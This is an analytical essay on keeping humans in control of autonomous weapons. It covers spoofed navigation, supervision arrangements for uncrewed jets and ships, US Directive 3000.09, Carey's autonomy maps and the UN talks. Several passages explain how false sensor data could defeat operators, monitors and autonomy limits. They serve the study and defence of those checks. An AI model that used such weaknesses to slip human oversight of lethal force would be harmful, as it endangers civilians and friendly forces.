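Suppose four armed jets are patrolling near a border when a spoofer shifts their satellite navigation readings several kilometres to one side. The outcome depends on where the human operators are.

With a pilot in every jet, four people can compare the map with the ground below, at least in clear weather. Each has only one aircraft to monitor but must also fly it, and all four are within reach of enemy missiles. If the radio fails, they can still see the ground and keep their authority, but they no longer receive information from the controllers. The gunship crew at Kunduz were in this position after an electronics failure cut off their video and messages.

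A pilot directing three uncrewed jets can use the fighter's radar to measure where each jet is relative to the fighter. This exposes the false position if the spoofer has misled only the uncrewed jets. If the spoofer has also shifted the fighter's position by the same amount, the measured distances still match the map, as they did in Park and Yoo's simulated swarm. The pilot then needs a landmark or an inertial sensor to find the error. Only the pilot is in danger, but the pilot has to fly a fighter while supervising three other aircraft. The radio link is harder to jam because it is short. If it fails, the pilot may see on radar that a jet has gone off course but be unable to call it back.

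A distant team can use ground radar, lists of friendly aircraft and extra staff, and its members can work in shifts. One member could be assigned only to compare the jets' reported positions with radar tracks. But if the team's map shows only what the jets report, extra staff have no independent data to check those reports against. Nobody is at risk in the air. The main weakness is the long-distance link to the jets, because one failure could cut off all four at once and leave nobody able to see them.

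| Arrangement | Independent channels | Workload | People at risk | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew on every platform | Direct view; wired instruments; radio contact with others | One platform each, plus flying or steering it | Every crew | Crew keep control but lose outside information |
| Crewed aircraft or ship directing others nearby | Its own radar and cameras; sometimes a direct view | Several platforms, plus its own | One crew | Uncrewed platforms follow their software; the crew may still observe them |
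| Distant team supervising a group | Ground radar and other units' reports, if the team receives them | Several platforms, shared among staff | Few or none near the target | The whole group may be on its own, unobserved |

### Judging a machine that is meant to surprise

Lieutenant Colonel Philip Jackson, who commanded an F-35 test squadron in California, told reporters in December 2024 that more autonomy in the aircraft might change a pilot's location, but "you're still going to be somewhere in the chain". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Leaders See ‘Human-Machine Teams’—Not Robots—as Future of Airpower* quotes him explaining that he needs a human to be responsible when life and death are at stake. He compared this with keeping pilots in airliners.

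Making an operator responsible for an attack serves a different purpose from having the operator correct errors. A commander can hold an officer in a distant control room responsible even if the officer's screen gave no hint that the target was wrong. Jackson's comparison also leaves out an advantage that airline pilots have in the cockpit. In the A320 experiment, pilots checked a false radio beam against the runway lights, which a pilot on the ground could see only through a camera.

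Major Greg Search was the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA. In autumn 2025 he supervised a YFQ-42A, one of the first two CCA designs, on the first live flight in which the programme's shared autonomy software controlled one of these jets. The software only had to hold an altitude and a speed and stay inside an area on a map, so it had to decide which way to turn. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) recalls that when it made an inappropriate turn, he ordered it onto a heading planned beforehand to reduce the risk of a collision. An expert on the software was on call throughout the flight, but Search doesn't expect to have one available in combat.

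Search noticed the error and restored safe flight during a simple, rehearsed task. Combat would be harder because operators, he argues, should stop treating unexpected behaviour as a malfunction. A conventional drone follows fixed instructions, even when it loses contact, so any departure from them suggests a fault. The new software may act unexpectedly because it has found a better solution. In Search's example, part of a patrol area closes and the aircraft cuts the corner instead of following the new boundary, which may be clever or wrong. He wants the Air Force to write one manual for all such aircraft that teaches operators to tell the difference.

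This advice makes spoofing harder to notice. Suppose an aircraft surprises its operator 21 times in a month, 20 times because it has found a better route and once because its position is false. An operator who stops it every time rejects 20 better routes, while one who has learned to welcome surprises may let the attack succeed. Studying the manoeuvre may not help, because it would make sense if the false position were true. A radar track from another aircraft would help, because it shows whether the reported position is correct, even when the flying looks normal.

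Search warns that sensor data may be worse in combat than in training. He proposes using simulators to map how reliable the software is at each task, and having operators compare each day's data with the data used in training. The comparison would reveal unusual data, such as noise from a jammer, but not data that a careful spoofer has made to look normal.

He also wants the manual to count the operator's free attention as part of the risk. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might be able to send an uncrewed jet one command every five minutes. At 250 metres a second, the jet would cover 75 kilometres between commands. According to Search, one person can fly one drone when landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds when the drones are patrolling fixed areas. The larger number assumes that almost nothing goes wrong. At the alert rate in the earlier example, a hundred drones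 would keep 20 people fully occupied.

Search expects that CCA software could one day control a flight from engine start to the return to base, "except for target selection and weapon employment". The pilot would still pick the target, though perhaps from a picture that the uncrewed jet's sensors supplied.

### The case for letting the machine decide

Once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, "let the AI do it", Frank Kendall, secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, said in a July 2026 discussion. Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) also reports his conditions: the service has to be confident that the machine is better, has to verify that it works within specific rules, and should demand that it start out better than people at their best. He argued that machines do not get frightened or tired, while armed people sometimes make mistakes because of their emotions.

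Kendall's evidence is stronger for flying than for choosing targets. He rode in an F-16 that AI flew against an experienced pilot, and judged the AI to be at least as good. Whenever the fight reached the minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, the AI climbed and then resumed its manoeuvre. That is impressive, but it depends on a correct altitude reading, and apparently nobody was falsifying the reading. Kendall also thinks AI would be perfect at deciding which pop-up targets to shoot on a rifle range, but the staff of a range don't try to trick the shooter into choosing the wrong target, as an enemy would.

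Average accuracy also doesn't show how errors cluster. If 100 crews each attack one target a day and choose wrongly 5% of the time, independently of one another, they will make about five wrong attacks on a typical day. Suppose 100 uncrewed aircraft with identical software choose wrongly only 2% of the time, but always for a shared reason, such as a corrupted map file. They might make no mistakes for 49 days and then attack 100 wrong targets on the fiftieth. These figures are invented, but the CCA models do share core software, which Search expects to spread to other services and perhaps to allies. He notes that a bug in the latest update could cancel the benefit of any amount of good training data.

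A person checking the machines would be most useful on that fiftieth day, provided they had a source of information that the corrupted file had not affected. Kendall suggests using intensive simulation to find out whether operators' interventions are necessary. Such a trial could settle much of the argument about the value of operators if it included false data. Otherwise, the results would probably suggest that operators hinder the machines.

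### Small crews on uncrewed ships

At sea, the argument for having people on board is partly about engines. The US Navy planned a Large Unmanned Surface Vessel of 1,000 to 2,000 tons that would carry missiles more cheaply than a destroyer. Congressional researchers described such ships as optionally or lightly crewed, since a few sailors might be on board, especially in the early years. In 2021 the converted test ship *Nomad* sailed more than 4,000 nautical miles from the US Gulf Coast to California almost entirely under computer control, though people steered it through the Panama Canal.

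Supporters of small crews want somebody on board to make decisions when the communications link is down. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School proposed a highly automated missile ship with a crew of about 15 for this reason. Opponents prefer a smaller, cheaper ship with no crew. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built *Defiant* without crew accommodation. Nobody on such a ship can repair a pump, so Congress made the Navy's larger programmes conditional on showing that engines and generators could run for 30 days without maintenance.

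An uncrewed ship is also easier to seize. In August 2022 an Iranian vessel towed a small American sailing drone and released it only after a US warship arrived. A small crew might deter a boarding party but could also be taken hostage.

A small crew would not necessarily be good at finding false data. A crew of fifteen working in three watches has five people on duty at a time, some of them in the engine room. The navy teams in the Lisbon simulator had more people than that for navigation alone, and some still strayed from the route. Sailors are most likely to catch a false position near a coast, where collisions are also most likely. A crew could be on board for harbours and busy straits, where they can see something, and leave before combat, but then nobody on board could decide about the missiles if the link failed later.

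### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy does not prescribe either arrangement. The current public version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on 25 January 2023. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

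The directive does not require a human to approve each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Such weapons are allowed, but most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive weapons are exempt if an operator supervises them and they attack objects rather than people, for instance to protect a base or ship from a mass attack.

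Even a *semi-autonomous* weapon, which may attack only targets that an operator has selected, needs no separate approval for each shot. The operator can select a whole group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and the weapon may then decide when to fire. "Any tank of this model" is too broad to count as a group. If a fighter pilot selects a flight of four enemy aircraft, a CCA could attack all four and still be semi-autonomous, but if it searched for other aircraft of the same type, it would be an autonomous weapon and need the senior review.

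A weapon's category depends on both what it can do and how the armed forces intend to use it, which leaves room for argument. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon a critical gap.

The directive also does not require a person on each platform. It covers both crewed and remotely controlled armed platforms, and it lets supervised weapons defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels without the senior review. It allows a weapon that protects a base to be elsewhere on the network.

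In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already pointed out that the 2012 version did not require a human in the loop and never used that phrase. The 2023 text does not use it either.

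The directive covers enemy interference much more fully. Weapons must work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and those that use AI must be "resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". It lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and cyberattacks among the causes of failure. Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers must verify that somebody will monitor changes in its data inputs and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators must receive "transparent feedback on system status", and relevant personnel must be able to audit the data sources.

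These requirements are demanding but don't include an independent channel for the operator. A weapon could apparently satisfy them with one clear, well-tested display that draws all its data from the same satellite receiver. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms. If a reconnaissance drone sends a false location to an armed drone, the directive covers only the armed drone. CSIS has argued that the definition should cover the whole chain of software that combines sensor data and selects targets.

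The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* gives less attention to lost communications than it used to. The 2012 version explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and attacking targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen "in the event of degraded or lost communications". The 2023 version has no such explicit rule and mentions "communications degradation" only as a possible cause of failure.

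The practical change may be small. Under the 2012 text, a weapon that broke this rule could still go to the senior review as an autonomous weapon. Under the 2023 text, a drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails is no longer semi-autonomous, so it too needs the review unless an exemption applies. The rule that a weapon unable to stay within its limits must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing" has part of the same effect. Without a link, such a weapon cannot obtain input, so it has to stop. But an approved autonomous weapon that can stay within its limits may carry on without a link. If a spoofer has falsified its position data, it may be outside those limits with no sign that it should stop.

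### A revision under way

Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 but added no major new limits. The officials who updated it wrote in War on the Rocks that such directives come up for review every ten years, and that the war in Ukraine had shown why AI-enabled weapons were necessary when electronic warfare could disrupt remotely piloted ones.

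On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. There is no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text appears to be still in force, though the Pentagon may have finished a draft without publishing it.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace and asked the defence secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks of shorter testing and faster fielding (Gallego, 2026). According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, he was particularly worried that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into harming allies or civilians, because the host country might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could provoke such a closure by feeding the weapon one false target, without destroying it or even saving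 its own troops.

Congress has also tightened its oversight of exceptions to the senior review, which the deputy secretary of defence can waive in urgent cases. A new law, summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the Pentagon to give notice of any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons for it, its expected duration and a description of the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) had asked for waivers to be rare and reviews to be transparent, and pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

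### Three versions of meaningful human control

Outside the Pentagon, the usual phrase is *meaningful human control*, which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced to the debate in 2013. Nearly everyone wants such control, but they disagree about when people should exercise it.

**Approval of each attack** requires a person to examine the target and decide every time. This gives the best chance of catching data that went wrong after launch, provided the person has a working link, enough time and a second source. Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that the war in Ukraine has effectively ended this requirement. Jamming cuts the link, operators have too many attacks to review, and their contribution often ends when the drone locks on, hundreds of metres from the target. He thinks that approving a machine's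 choice within seconds is only a formality.

Carey has shown that approval cannot be the main safeguard everywhere, but he goes too far when he calls a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions "worse than none at all". He accepts that fibre-optic drones keep their link, and an interceptor pilot who sees empty sky where the radar indicated a drone needs only a few seconds to hold off.

Under **control through design and command**, people decide beforehand what the weapon may attack and under which rules, and commanders answer for the result. The American directive and the "wider loop" view associated with the Netherlands are both close to this position. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate judgment over force. He also distinguished AI that supports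 attacks from AI that controls them.

Carey gives the example of Aegis warships, whose commanders select a set of automatic responses to expected threats instead of approving each interception. Octopus supervisors in Ukraine work in a similar way. Carey also cites a proposal by David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, under which commanders would assign weights to legal considerations and the software would record them. These decisions are deliberate and easy to trace, but they come too early to correct a position that a spoofer falsifies an hour later. Carey notes that changing a drone's instructions in flight requires the link that jamming cuts.

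**Limits by place and time.** Carey's own answer is a map of permitted autonomy, which would work like this:

1. Testers certify how reliably each system can carry out each kind of task.
2. A commander divides the battlefield into cells, classifies the risk in each and sets the most autonomy a system may use there, for a limited time.
3. The crew load the map before launch.
4. In flight, the system compares its position and clock with the map, and changes its behaviour when it enters a new cell.
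5. When the permitted time runs out, it drops to its most restrictive mode until somebody loads a new map.

In an area with no civilians or friendly troops, a well-rated drone could attack a defined class of target by itself. Near a hospital, only a higher-rated system could do so, and others would need direct human control. The idea builds on existing practice, since armies already restrict fire by area and time. The International Committee of the Red Cross has also called for limits on the area, duration and scale of autonomous attacks, and for human supervision.

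When data is false, the map has an advantage over the other two positions because its limit reduces the harm even if nobody notices the error. If a drone mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher in a cell that really is free of civilians and friendly troops, it wastes a missile on an enemy lorry or an empty one.

That protection depends on the drone's position data being correct, and a spoofer falsifies that data. Carey deals with jamming. He expects drones to navigate by inertial sensors, and would withdraw a drone's autonomy when its position became too uncertain for the cell. Suppose the uncertainty grows by 10 metres a minute and a drone must stay at least three times the uncertainty away from the next cell. A drone 600 metres from a hospital's cell would lose its autonomy after 20 minutes. Oktenli recommends this kind of automatic withdrawal of authority.

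A spoofed drone might keep its permission under an autonomy map. In Park and Yoo's simulated autopilot, a drift of 20 centimetres a second raised no alarm. At that rate, the drone's position estimate would be off by 600 metres after 50 minutes, while its estimate of uncertainty stayed small. An autonomy map therefore needs a navigation source that the spoofer can't affect, such as a camera that recognises the ground.

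The map can also be wrong. Civilians move, and a cell that was empty when a commander classified it may contain refugees an hour later. Carey acknowledges that keeping the classifications right as the battle moves is "the real work". He expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells, and would let it draft the maps while commanders decide which to use. A commander who approves a machine's draft without other information would be in the same position as the operator who approves its targets, though with more time to decide.

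### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have debated these positions for 13 years, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Drafts that government experts discussed in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase broad enough to fit all three positions.

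The experts' mandate was to draw up elements of an instrument by the end of 2026, without prejudging whether it would be legally binding. In November 2026 the governments decided to develop international rules. The United States and Russia have both opposed a binding instrument.

Their positions matter because the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. States that want a treaty could turn to the UN General Assembly, where 166 countries supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The Assembly could adopt a treaty without the consent of the major military powers, but the treaty would not bind those that refused to join.
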